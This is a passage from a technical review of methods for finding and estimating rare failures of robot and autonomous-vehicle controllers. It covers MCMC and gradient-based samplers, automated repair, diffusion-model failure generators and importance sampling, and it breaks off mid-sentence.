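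Seeing a wrong action clearly reduced participants' trust in the policy and their willingness to use it, and made them think it needed more help. A missing critical state had no significant effect on these ratings, and the only sign that participants had noticed it was a weak tendency to take control more often. Almost half of the participants who saw a correct set would still have taken control in a situation much like one they had just watched the policy handle properly.

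This matters for RoCUS because its most useful finding on the arm was that there were no successful runs on the right. Nothing in the left-hand runs looked wrong, so the tester had to notice what was missing. If people tend to overlook what is missing, a tester should show the sampled targets next to ordinary ones, as Zhou and colleagues did in their plots, or sample the failures directly. The Pong study can only suggest that people have this tendency, because it used a simple game and had about 12 people per condition. Huang and colleagues also ran a study with trained policies, in which people's trust became more appropriate after they saw critical states than after they watched the policy act.

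Better examples may not be enough for complicated behaviour. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) notes that earlier attempts to teach people a robot's policy through demonstrations seem to have reached a limit, even with several kinds of extra help. One possible reason is that those lessons showed only correct behaviour. Narayan taught participants the policies of two simulated robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that delivers a package, earns a reward at recharge stations and is penalised for driving through mud. The display showed the mud and stations as plain coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud or recharging.

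Some participants also saw the robot do something it would not really do and had to correct it. The results suggest that seeing these incorrect demonstrations and explaining their reasoning aloud helped people remember the policy over time. Participants who tried to work out what the robot was being rewarded for predicted its actions best. Booth likewise recommends showing people how the robot might have behaved but didn't.

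RoCUS could supply the material for such lessons. A tester could show someone a sampled layout, ask them to draw the path they expect, and then play the actual run. The same exercise would provide the missing user study. One group would see posterior samples and another would see the same number of ordinary runs. Both groups would then predict the robot's path in new layouts, some ordinary and some likely to bring out the behaviour.

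## Samplers that use simulator gradients, and repair of the failures found

A layout in the RoCUS arena has 30 coordinates. Testing how gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements could make a robot fail usually takes many more numbers, because these disturbances act at every time step. Ten random pushes a second for five seconds take 50 numbers if each time step needs one, and 300 if each needs six.

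A random walk works badly on such long lists. A controller that balances a pendulum can recover from almost any single push, so the pendulum usually falls only if many pushes reinforce each other. The random walk nudges each push up or down independently, and most of the changes cancel out. With 50 pushes, on average only a fiftieth of a nudge's squared length lies along any one direction, such as the one in which all the pushes grow together. The rest of the nudge doesn't bring the pendulum closer to falling, but it can make the sequence less probable, and the algorithm may then reject it.

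### Following the gradient

If the tester can differentiate the simulator, the sampler can calculate which changes to the disturbances would raise the posterior density. It uses the gradient of the log posterior, which has one entry per disturbance showing how quickly the log of the posterior density rises as that disturbance increases. This gradient is the sum of the gradient of the log score, which moves the disturbances towards the target behaviour, and the gradient of the log prior, which moves them back towards ordinary values.

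Automatic differentiation computes the whole list by applying the chain rule backwards through the rollout. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this backward pass takes about as much compute as a fixed number of simulations, however many inputs there are, but that the program needs access to every state the rollout passed through. Changing one push at a time and rerunning the simulator would take 50 extra rollouts.

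The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) adds the gradient to the random walk:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* ∇log p(*x*) + √(2*ε*) *η*

Here *x* is the current list of disturbances, *x*′ is the proposal, p is the posterior, *ε* is the step size and *η* is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. When the gradient is zero, the formula gives an ordinary random walk.

For example, if each of the 50 pushes is measured in standard deviations, then *z*, their sum divided by √50, also has a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary runs. The pendulum falls if *z* reaches 5, and the score is exp(−(5 − *z*)²/(2*σ*²)) with *σ* = 0.5. If *z* is currently 0 and *ε* is 0.05, the gradient term raises *z* by 1, by adding 0.14 to every push. The random term changes *z* by about 0.3 in either direction, and a random walk with the same noise would move *z* only by that amount.

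The proposals are no longer symmetric, because a step towards failure is more likely than the reverse step. MALA therefore uses the full Metropolis–Hastings acceptance ratio, with the proposal density

*q*(*x*′|*x*) ∝ exp(−‖*x*′ − *x* − *ε*∇log p(*x*)‖² / 4*ε*)

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient to take many steps before it accepts or rejects a proposal. It treats the current list as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is minus the log posterior, so probable failures lie in valleys. The algorithm kicks the ball in a random direction, computes its frictionless motion in short steps and proposes its final position. It accepts the proposal with probability min{1, exp(energy before − energy after)}, where the energy is the ball's height plus its kinetic energy. Perfectly computed motion would conserve energy, so rejections come only from the error introduced by the finite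 steps.

The tester still has to choose how long the ball rolls. A common variant, the No-U-Turn Sampler, sets this automatically by extending the path until it starts to double back. *Tempered Sequential Monte Carlo for Trajectory and Policy Optimization with Differentiable Dynamics* (Yang, 2026) uses it to sample controllers rather than failures, but the algorithm is the same. Every short step needs a new gradient, so one proposal can take dozens of rollouts.

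### Sampling the failures of three systems

Delecki and colleagues used the No-U-Turn Sampler to draw from the failure distribution. Their yes-or-no definition of failure leaves safe runs with no gradient to follow, so they measured how far each safe run was from failing, Δ, and scored it

exp(−Δ²/2*σ*²)

For the car approaching a pedestrian, Δ is the smallest distance between the two. Every failure has a Δ of zero and scores 1. The score is the same as the RoCUS score with a target distance of zero, except that Delecki and colleagues set *σ*² directly and found that values from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well.

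The smoothing lets near misses into the sample, sometimes in large numbers. Delecki and colleagues illustrate this with a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, which counts as a failure if it is above 5 or below −5. With *σ*² = 0.1, only about 8% of correctly drawn samples would be failures, and with *σ*² = 0.01 about half would be. The tester can discard the near misses, and the remaining failures will still be in the right proportions because all failures have the same score.

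In the first of the three systems, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning kept a pendulum upright against random torques. The pendulum failed if it tilted more than 0.5 radians (about 29°), beyond which its motor was too weak to recover. The second system was the car at the crosswalk. The third was a lunar lander that had to estimate its height and speed from noisy sensors and failed if it hit the ground at more than 6 metres per second.

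Delecki and colleagues compared their sampler with plain random sampling and with particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that runs many simulations side by side and uses no gradients. For each system, every method drew the same number of samples. The table shows each method's share of samples that were failures and its total running time.

| System | Samples | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs | Random sampling |
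| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 10,000 | 0.98 (22 min) | 0.0002 (27 min) | 0.003 (2 min) |
| Car and pedestrian | 20,000 | 0.78 (40 min) | 0.17 (40 min) | 0.0005 (3 min) |
| Lunar lander | 30,000 | 0.16 (375 min) | 0.00024 (810 min) | 0.00003 (13 min) |

Random sampling is much faster per sample, so failures per minute is a fairer comparison. By that measure, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found about 30 times as many failures as random sampling for the pendulum and over 100 times as many for the other two. Delecki and colleagues report a speed-up of only 5 to 10 times, which is inconsistent with these rates and times. The lander figure is very uncertain, because random sampling found only about one failure. The ratios also overstate the gain, because successive MCMC samples resemble each other.

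The most probable lander failure shows why the gradient helps. Early in the descent, small sensor errors make the lander's altitude estimate slightly too low. Larger errors in the opposite direction then stop the lander from increasing its thrust at the critical moment. A random walk would have to find this sequence of errors by chance.

With the car, the two gradient-free methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed speed or direction, including extreme cases where the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. A designer may not want to count these as failures of the car, and they raise the question of how to assign blame.

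### An asymmetry in the pendulum controller

A pendulum's physics is the same in both directions, but the trained network did not prevent falls equally well in both. The torque sequences behind falls in the negative direction had a mean log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −28.1 in the positive direction, which corresponds to a factor of about 44,000 in probability density. The pendulum also tended to fall directly in the negative direction, whereas some falls in the positive direction began with a pause. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this network may resist positive disturbances better.

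The sample is a less reliable guide to how often each kind of fall happens. The mean over all the sampled failures was −24.7, which implies that about two thirds of them were positive. The 30 or so failures from plain random sampling, which gets the proportions right on average, had a mean of −18.4, close to the mean for negative falls alone, so most real falls would probably be negative. The mismatch may have arisen because each of the ten chains stayed on the side where it first found failures.

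### Repairing the design as well

Zhou and colleagues repaired their robot arm by hand, after working out from the samples what was probably wrong. Dawson and Fan automate the repair by sampling designs in the same way as failures. A design is anything the engineer can change, such as a planned route or the weights of a neural network. Each design's probability is proportional to

prior × exp(−average cost over the current failures)

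so good designs are those that the engineer considers reasonable and that withstand the failures found so far. The sign of the cost is the opposite of the one in their exponential-cost posterior for failures.

Once the design changes, the old failures may no longer matter and new ones may appear. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two:

1. Draw a set of designs and a set of conditions from their priors.
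2. Move the designs towards ones that withstand the current conditions, using several MCMC steps.
3. Pick the best design, and move the conditions towards ones that make it fail.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with tempering if necessary.

In the final rounds, Dawson and Fan often switch off the noise, so the sampler follows the gradient. They found that this could noticeably lower the cost without making the predicted failures less diverse.

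They tested the method in five environments:

| Environment | The designer chooses | What varies | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-robot search | Routes of 6 or 12 seekers | Routes of 10 or 20 hiders | A hider escapes detection |
| Drone formation | Routes of 5 or 10 drones | Wind and strength of radio links | The drones come close to losing contact |
| Power grid | Generator settings | State of 20 or 80 transmission lines | Voltage or power goes outside its limits |
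| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | A network with about 1,800 parameters | Starting altitude, angles and rotation | The aircraft hits the ground |
| Arm pushing an object aside | A network with about 1,200 parameters | The object's size, weight, balance and friction, and errors in measuring it | The object tips over |

One baseline was domain randomisation, which looks for the design with the best average result over random conditions. The other was adversarial gradient descent, which also alternates between conditions and designs but follows the gradient without random noise, so it tends to settle on the nearest bad case.

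Each method returned a design and a small set of predicted failures, usually ten for the sampler. A method can look successful on its own predictions because the design may have improved only on the cases the method found. Dawson and Fan therefore also ran each design on 100,000 random conditions. On the formation and power-grid problems, the designs from both baselines handled every predicted failure, but the random conditions still produced a long tail of bad outcomes. On the search problem, adversarial gradient descent predicted useful failures but domain randomisation did not. The sampler's predictions matched the worst outcomes on all three problems, with or without gradients.

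In the search problem, the sampler's design was slightly better than the one from adversarial gradient descent, but no better than the one from domain randomisation. In the power grid, the sampler's design cost more to run when nothing went wrong, but led to far fewer very bad outcomes. Dawson and Fan suggest mixing predicted failures with ordinary conditions during repair, which seems sensible because a robot spends most of its time in ordinary conditions.

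A repair can also change behaviour that the cost function doesn't measure. In RADIUM, the later version of the method by Dawson and colleagues, a simulated car on a highway learned to avoid a risky overtaking manoeuvre. That made it safer, but an owner might notice that it now stays behind slow traffic. It would be worth searching an automatically repaired controller for other behaviours, such as long delays or hard braking.

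### What the convergence theorem covers

Dawson and Fan also prove a limit on how many MALA steps each round needs. The theorem has three conditions:

- The cost is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance.
- Outside a ball of radius *R*, the log of the prior curves downwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least *m*.
- *m* is greater than *L*, so that far from the centre the prior's curve outweighs any bumps in the cost.

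With a suitable step size, the number of steps then grows no faster than *d*² ln(1/*δ*), apart from logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of coordinates and *δ* is the largest error the tester will accept in the probability of any event. This polynomial growth in *d* seems encouraging for problems with hundreds of disturbances.

The formula leaves out a constant, however, which Dawson and Fan give in their appendix:

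e^(40*LR*²)

The constant grows exponentially with the square of the radius *R* of the region where the log posterior may be bumpy. If *LR*² is 0.1, the constant is about 55. If *LR*² is 1, it is about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful limit on the number of steps in a real run. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual number could be far smaller.

The radius also determines whether the theorem is useful in the cases that interest a tester most, those with several separate kinds of failure. The log of a bell-curve prior curves downwards everywhere, so *R* can be zero and the constant is 1. But if *m* is greater than *L*, the log posterior also curves downwards everywhere and has only one peak, which rules out two separate kinds of failure. The posterior can have several peaks only if the log prior is flat or bumpy somewhere, and *R* has to cover that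 region. If the prior is roughly flat across a box, the distance from the centre to a corner grows as √*d*, so the constant grows exponentially with the number of coordinates and cancels the benefit of the polynomial.

The theorem also gives no corresponding limit for a random walk, so it cannot show that gradients are faster. The evidence for gradients comes from the experiments, where the gradient-based sampler usually needed fewer rounds and had a larger advantage in problems with more dimensions. Dawson and Fan put the gain at about a factor of two, but computing gradients typically made each run take two to three times as long. Gradients may therefore have saved no time on some of the smaller problems.

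### Where gradients are missing or misleading

To get a gradient, the tester has to differentiate the whole loop, including the controller, the physics and any camera images. Delecki and colleagues could not differentiate the lander's original controller because it looked up its actions in a table. They trained a neural network to imitate the table and tested the network instead, so the failures they found are strictly failures of the network rather than of the original controller.

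Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and image renderer for RADIUM because the standard driving simulator, CARLA, was not differentiable. More differentiable simulators are now available. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several that compute gradients on graphics processors, including Brax, the MJX version of MuJoCo, and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton. Computing gradients still takes a lot of time for some tasks. In the RADIUM tests, it added about 10% to the running time of a grasping simulation, but made a drone simulation with a camera take more than four times as long.

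Contact between solid objects is a harder problem. If a robot's elbow passes a millimetre from a shelf, the shelf exerts no force on it, so the derivative of the robot's motion doesn't reveal that a slightly different path would hit the shelf. A score based on distance to the shelf gives some guidance until contact, but what happens afterwards may be completely different. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that rigid contact violates the smoothness condition in their theorem.

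Even a correct gradient may be of little use near such a jump. Shu and colleagues review evidence that gradient-free methods can do better in these situations. They also point out that two simulators with the same physics can return different derivatives, because one differentiates the steps the program took and the other differentiates the equations those steps approximate.

Bad gradients matter less for a sampler than for an optimiser. The acceptance step in MALA compares the true posterior densities of the current and proposed points, so a bad gradient produces bad proposals but does not change the distribution the algorithm eventually samples. This holds as long as the program computes the gradient the same way for the forward and reverse steps. Bad proposals do slow the sampling, possibly by a great deal.

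The RADIUM results fit this account. In the tasks with cameras, one object can suddenly hide another, which can make the gradients erratic, and adversarial gradient descent did no better than a search without gradients. RADIUM produced controllers with low failure rates both with and without gradients, and did better with them on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues credit the acceptance step, which can reject the large jumps that bad gradients produce.

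### Testing the predictions on real robots

A simulated failure is useful only if the real robot would fail in a similar way. Dawson and Fan tried their search patterns with three seekers and five hiders on the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots that researchers can use remotely. The hiders easily escaped the original pattern by following the predicted routes, but they could not escape the repaired one. On a Franka arm, the original controller knocked over a bottle while pushing it, and the repaired controller did not. These demonstrations did not measure how often each design fails.

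Dawson and colleagues later ran a more informative test with a car at one-tenth scale that drove partly by camera. The crash they had predicted in simulation also happened on the track. They then drove the original and the repaired controllers under 20 random conditions each:

| Controller | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 real runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
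| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The repair seems to have helped in both settings, but the 25% and 5% failure rates represent only five failures before the repair and one after it, in 20 runs each. If the repair had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 9% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the simulator underestimated the failure rate. If the original controller's true failure rate were 4.4%, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 700 sets of 20 runs. In this case, the simulator identified dangerous situations better than it predicted how often the car would crash.

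No search in simulation can find a failure that the simulator doesn't model. Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and dropped data packets as examples. In the pushing task, a rough patch on the table could catch the edge of the bottle, but the simulated table was perfectly flat. The simulator could also predict failures that would never happen, because it left out the drop in friction when a bottle starts to slide, which can stop the bottle from tipping.

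*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, measured how many real failures a simulator can miss. It tested a small racing car following a curved path and an arm pushing a T-shaped block. The group first ran 900 evenly spaced scenarios in simulation at each of several noise levels. They then used the real robot to run some of the scenarios that were safe in simulation, since unknown failures might be among them. A statistical model combined both sets of results to predict which other scenarios would fail, and each further real test came from those it currently predicted to be safe.

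The arm failed in nine of its 20 test scenarios, and the car in 11 of its 20. Without real runs, the model predicted only one of the arm's failures and four of the car's. The simulator had left out the limits of the arm's reach and the way the car's tyres slip at speed. With 20 real runs for the arm and 30 for the car, the model predicted eight of the arm's failures and all 11 of the car's. The improvement is large, but each scenario had only two parameters, and 20 runs would cover a wind field with 1,280 parameters much less well.

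The group's later work focuses on making the best use of a few expensive tests. In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add an expert's feedback to a statistical model of the failures, then use the model to choose new tests likely to reveal different kinds of failure.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, treat the simulator as a biased source of hints. They fit a model to the real results and use nearby simulated results to adjust its predictions:

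corrected risk = average predicted real risk + *β* × (average simulated risk in a second sample of nearby scenarios − average simulated risk in the scenarios used for the prediction)

The factor *β* depends on how closely the simulated results track the model's predictions of the real ones, and shrinks to zero if the two are unrelated. The method then chooses scenarios that have a high corrected risk and differ from those already tested.

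One test used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk and turn at commanded speeds. With 30 runs on the target system, ten random and 20 chosen by the method, about 60% were failures, compared with 50% for the strongest alternative. For the most severe failures, the shares were 20% and zero. These are averages over only two repetitions. The paper reports up to twice as many failures as the baselines found across all its tasks.

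The benefit depended on the simulator. The low-fidelity results helped in a test of how well a car's vision system detected other vehicles, where their correlation with the model's predictions was about 0.5. In a driving test, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred. *β* fell almost to zero, and the low-fidelity results added little to the high-fidelity ones.

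## Learned generators of rare failures, and estimating how often they occur

A generative model trains on examples and then produces new ones like them, as image generators do with pictures. If it trains on disturbances that brought a robot close to failure, it can learn to generate disturbances that make the robot fail. The simulator only has to supply the outcome of each run, so this method works even without usable gradients.

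Training the model requires examples of failure, but a fairly safe robot provides almost none. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with DiFS, a method that trains the model in rounds, each on runs closer to failure than the last.

### How the generator learns

DiFS uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Here it produces a list of disturbances, such as the sensor error at each moment of a flight. Training takes a known list, *x*₀, and gradually buries it in noise:

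*x*ₖ = √(1 − *v*ₖ) *x*ₖ₋₁ + √*v*ₖ *η*

The small number *v*ₖ sets how much noise step *k* adds, and *η* is a fresh list of draws from a standard normal distribution. If *v*ₖ is 0.02 at every step, the original list shrinks to less than 2% of its size after 400 steps, and the result is almost pure noise. A neural network learns to undo these steps one at a time. To generate a new list, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until the noise is gone. The generated lists can fall into separate groups, such as pushes to the left and pushes to the right, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

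The network also receives a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from failing. For a lander that has to touch down on a pad, this is the distance to the edge of the pad. The algorithm works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 lists of disturbances from the prior, simulate them and record their scores.
2. Train the model on these lists and scores, and set the current threshold at the median score.
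3. Ask the model for 10,000 new lists, with requested scores spread evenly between the failure threshold and the current one.
4. Simulate the new lists and add them, with their actual scores, to the collection.
5. Retrain the model on every collected run that scored below the current threshold, then lower the threshold to the median of the new scores.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the current threshold reaches the failure threshold.

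In the early rounds the model has to extrapolate, so many of its lists miss the requested score. These lists are still correct training examples because the simulator records the score each one actually produced.

The collection contains far more near-failures than ordinary operation would produce. In principle this doesn't distort the result, because the model learns which disturbances go with each score, not how common each score is. In practice errors can carry over, because if an early model stops generating one kind of failure, later rounds contain few examples of that failure to learn from. DiFS also has no acceptance step like the one in Metropolis–Hastings to correct the proportions.

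### Results on five systems

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on a toy problem and four simulated machines:

| System | What varies | Numbers per run | Failure | Frequency in ordinary runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy problem | Two standard normal draws | 2 | The first is beyond ±3 and the second is above 3 | 1 in 275,000 |
| Pendulum | Torque | 100 | Tilts more than 30° | 1 in 4,800 |
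| Car at an intersection | Errors in the other car's observed position and velocity | 96 | The cars almost touch | 1 in 5,000 |
| Lunar lander | Errors in observed position and orientation | 400 | Lands off the pad | 1 in 1.8 million |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Errors in observed orientation and rotation | 1,200 | Hits the ground | About 1 in 10,000 |

DiFS used 50,000 simulations for each of the first two problems and 100,000 for each of the others. With the lander, 100,000 ordinary runs would have about a 5% chance of including at least one failure. To collect 1,000 true failures for comparison, the researchers had to simulate two billion ordinary landings, which would take 520 days on one processor core. DiFS took about seven hours on a machine with a graphics card.

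They also ran two other methods with the same number of simulations. The cross-entropy method draws disturbances from an adjustable distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves. It simulates them, picks the most dangerous ones, refits the distribution to those and repeats. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find a likely failure.

The researchers compared the generated failures with the true ones by drawing a neighbourhood around each true failure, out to its fifth-nearest true neighbour. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated failure falls into, divided by five, so it is high when generated failures lie where true ones are common. The failure rate is the share of generated runs that fail. Each cell below gives density, coverage and failure rate, in that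 order. The paper's first version, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), also gives the full results.

| System | DiFS | Cross-entropy method | Adaptive stress testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy problem | 1.00, 0.98, 0.90 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.18 | 0.50, 0.11, 0.87 |
| Pendulum | 0.87, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.47, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.12, 0.34 |
| Intersection | 0.91, 0.88, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.06, 0.88 | 0.37, 0.05, 0.85 |
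| Lunar lander | 0.65, 0.88, 0.67 | No failures found | 0.11, 0.03, 0.91 |
| F-16 | 0.89, 0.98, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.34, 0.42 | 0.16, 0.00, 0.41 |

DiFS had the best density and coverage on every problem, but not always the highest failure rate. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of its runs, but these failures were so alike that they covered only 3% of the true range. That might be enough for a tester who needs one example to debug, but a tester who wants to know all the ways the lander can miss the pad would need DiFS.

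These scores are less informative about whether each kind of failure appears in the right proportion. Suppose a pendulum falls left and right equally often, but a generator produces 70% left and 30% right falls. If the generator is otherwise perfect, its expected coverage drops only from about 97% to 95%, and its density hardly changes. The paper also reports the toy problem's coverage inconsistently, as 0.98 in one place and 0.84 in another.

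The generated disturbances can also help explain the failures. Delecki and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the lists of disturbances. For the pendulum, the lists formed two groups, one for a steady push in each direction. For the lander, the two groups corresponded to steady errors in observed position and orientation that made it drift sideways.

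### Failures at a road intersection

DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction for a car crossing an intersection. Its model takes the starting positions and velocities of the tested car and one other car, and generates sensor errors that might make them collide. The model is trained entirely on data from its own simulations, without crash records or driving logs.

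They trained a separate model for each of the four roads the other car could come from. The tested car always came from the south. To find enough true failures, they ran about 770 million ordinary simulations over three weeks on a computer cluster. When a cell in the table below has two values, the first is for the diffusion model and the second is for the cross-entropy method.

| Other car comes from | Failures in ordinary runs | Failures in generated runs | Density | Coverage |
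| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South | 0.00015% | 21% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |

The diffusion model did far better than the cross-entropy method when the other car came from the south, where failures were rarest and the cross-entropy method found none. When the other car came from the north, the cross-entropy method produced nearly three times as many failures per run as the diffusion model, though they were less varied. Ordinary sampling produces a failure in the north case about once in 1,300 attempts. After 90 hours of training, the diffusion model's failure rate was only about six times that, a small improvement for that much training.

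Coverage was 0.43 for the west, which means that the model missed more than half of the neighbourhoods, although Wang and colleagues conclude that coverage was high in every scenario. They chose a level of sensor noise that would make failures frequent enough to study, so the rates in the table don't describe a real car.

A trained generator can also be useful while the car is driving. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses similar models into faster ones that generate possible failures in real time. In simulation, a planner that took these into account had fewer failures and fewer delays than a standard driving controller.

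### What the samples leave out

The 67% failure rate that DiFS achieved on the lander describes the generator. The lander itself fails about once in 1.8 million landings, and nobody could work that out from the generated failures alone. The same is true of MCMC samples. The failure distribution is

p(*x* | failure) = 1[*x* fails] × p(*x*) / *P*

where p(*x*) is the prior density of the disturbances, and 1[*x* fails] is 1 if they cause a failure and 0 otherwise. The normalising constant *P* is the total probability of failure. Metropolis–Hastings never computes it, although it is the one number that would show how common failures are.

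The failure rate can matter a great deal when choosing between two controllers. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, compared two neural networks that play a car-racing game. The networks' average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but the first scored 150 or less about 25 times in a million races, and the second only about 10 times. A tester with 1,000 sampled failures from each network could study how each one fails, but would not learn from those samples that the first fails more than twice as often.

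The simplest way to estimate *P* is to simulate *N* ordinary runs and count the share that fail. Each run adds 1 to the count with probability *P* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *P*(1 − *P*). The standard error of the share is therefore √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*), and dividing by *P* gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − *P*) / (*N* × *P*))

To estimate a failure probability of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10%, *N* has to be about a million. A million runs contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. To be 95% confident of landing within 10% of the true probability, the tester needs nearly four million runs. For the lander, even a standard error of 10% takes about 180 million runs.

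### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws disturbances from a different distribution, *q*(*x*), that causes failures more often. It then corrects for the change. The failure probability is the integral of the prior density over all the disturbances that cause failure, and multiplying and dividing by *q* leaves it unchanged:

*P* = ∫ 1[*x* fails] p(*x*) d*x* = ∫ 1[*x* fails] × (p(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × *q*(*x*) d*x*

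The last expression is an average over draws from *q*, so the tester can estimate it from *N* such draws:

estimate of *P* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ᵢ × 1[*x*ᵢ fails],  with *w*ᵢ = p(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

This is the same kind of weight used earlier to adjust old samples for a new task prior. The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as *q* can produce every disturbance that causes a failure.

For example, suppose a system fails whenever a single standard normal disturbance exceeds 3.72, which happens once in 10,000 runs. The tester shifts the bell curve to centre it at 3.72. About half of the runs now fail, but a failure at the threshold has a weight of only about 0.001. Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% then takes about 420 runs instead of a million.

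The method can also be badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the system also fails below −3.72, so the true failure probability is two in 10,000. The shifted curve produces a value that low about once in 20 trillion runs. Such a run would have a weight of about a billion, so the estimate is still correct on average. But any realistic test would include no such runs, and the tester would get a stable estimate of one in 10,000, half the true value.

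*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends drawing some of the runs from ordinary conditions as a safeguard. If these make up a tenth of the runs, *q* is always at least a tenth of *p*, so no weight can exceed 10. In the example, 100,000 runs would include 10,000 ordinary ones, which would contain about one failure at the low end. With its weight of 10, that failure would double the estimate, and the tester would notice that failures had been missing.

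The ideal *q* is the failure distribution itself. Every draw would then fail and have a weight of exactly *P*, so one run would give the answer. But computing the weight requires the normalised density, which contains the unknown *P*. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, note that this ideal is impossible in practice, so testers must approximate it with a distribution whose density they can compute. Computing the density is harder for a diffusion model than for a bell curve. Delecki and colleagues mention that diffusion models could supply densities, but they do not use DiFS to estimate failure probabilities.

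### Earlier rare-event simulation

Rare-event simulation estimates very small probabilities from simulated runs. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to do this for complete self-driving systems on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks on traffic recordings to imitate human drivers, and varied the cars' starting positions and speeds, along with 404 of the driver network's weights. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

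In each round, their algorithm refits *q* to the most dangerous runs, typically the worst 1%, weighting each by p/*q* so that likely dangers count more. In scenarios drawn from the learned distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. Sideswipes were also common, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives side impacts lower values than front or rear ones.

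The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling, not counting the runs needed to learn *q*. For a driving system that used laser sensors, learning took 500,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, the next 100,000 runs gave an estimate about as precise as 250,000 ordinary runs would have given, so ordinary sampling would have needed fewer runs in total for a single estimate. The trade-off was better for a camera-based system, where learning took 20,000 runs and the method then produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling.

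A tester can also estimate a small probability by splitting it into a product of larger ones. For example, a probability of one in 100,000 can be split into five levels, each with a probability of one in ten. If the tester estimates each level's probability from 1,000 independent runs, the combined relative error is about 21%. Plain sampling would need over two million runs to match this. However, the runs at each level must come from that level's distribution, and moving samples from one level to the next takes extra simulations.

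Neural bridge sampling, the method that Sinha and colleagues used on the racing networks, follows this approach. It gradually raises the weight on dangerous runs, much as tempering does, and uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to move the samples at each level. If ρₖ is the density at level *k* before normalisation, and *Z*ₖ is its normalising constant, then

*Z*ₖ/*Z*ₖ₋₁ = average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) at level *k* − 1 ÷ average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) at level *k*

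Multiplying these ratios gives the constant for the last level, and a final correction turns it into the failure probability. Each ratio is accurate only if its two levels overlap well. To increase the overlap, the method trains a normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that reshapes the samples at each level into a standard bell curve.

In one test, a rocket had to land on a pad despite random gusts, described by 100 numbers. It failed with a probability of about 1 in 43,000. With the same number of simulations, the typical error was about 10% for neural bridge sampling and 105% for plain sampling. The gain was smaller for the racing networks, where the researchers had to replace the missing gradients with those of a fitted statistical model. On a toy problem, plain sampling was more efficient for failures more common than about 1 in 1,000.

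Sinha and colleagues also tested a controller for a small car on a hill. Other researchers had formally verified that the controller would score above 90 from any starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed to score above 90 about 16 times in a million.

### Choosing each disturbance from the current state

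A distribution over a whole run has to describe hundreds of disturbances at once. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, instead choose them one time step at a time. In their method, SPAIS, a small neural network takes the current state *s* of the simulation and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for the next disturbance. The weight of a run is

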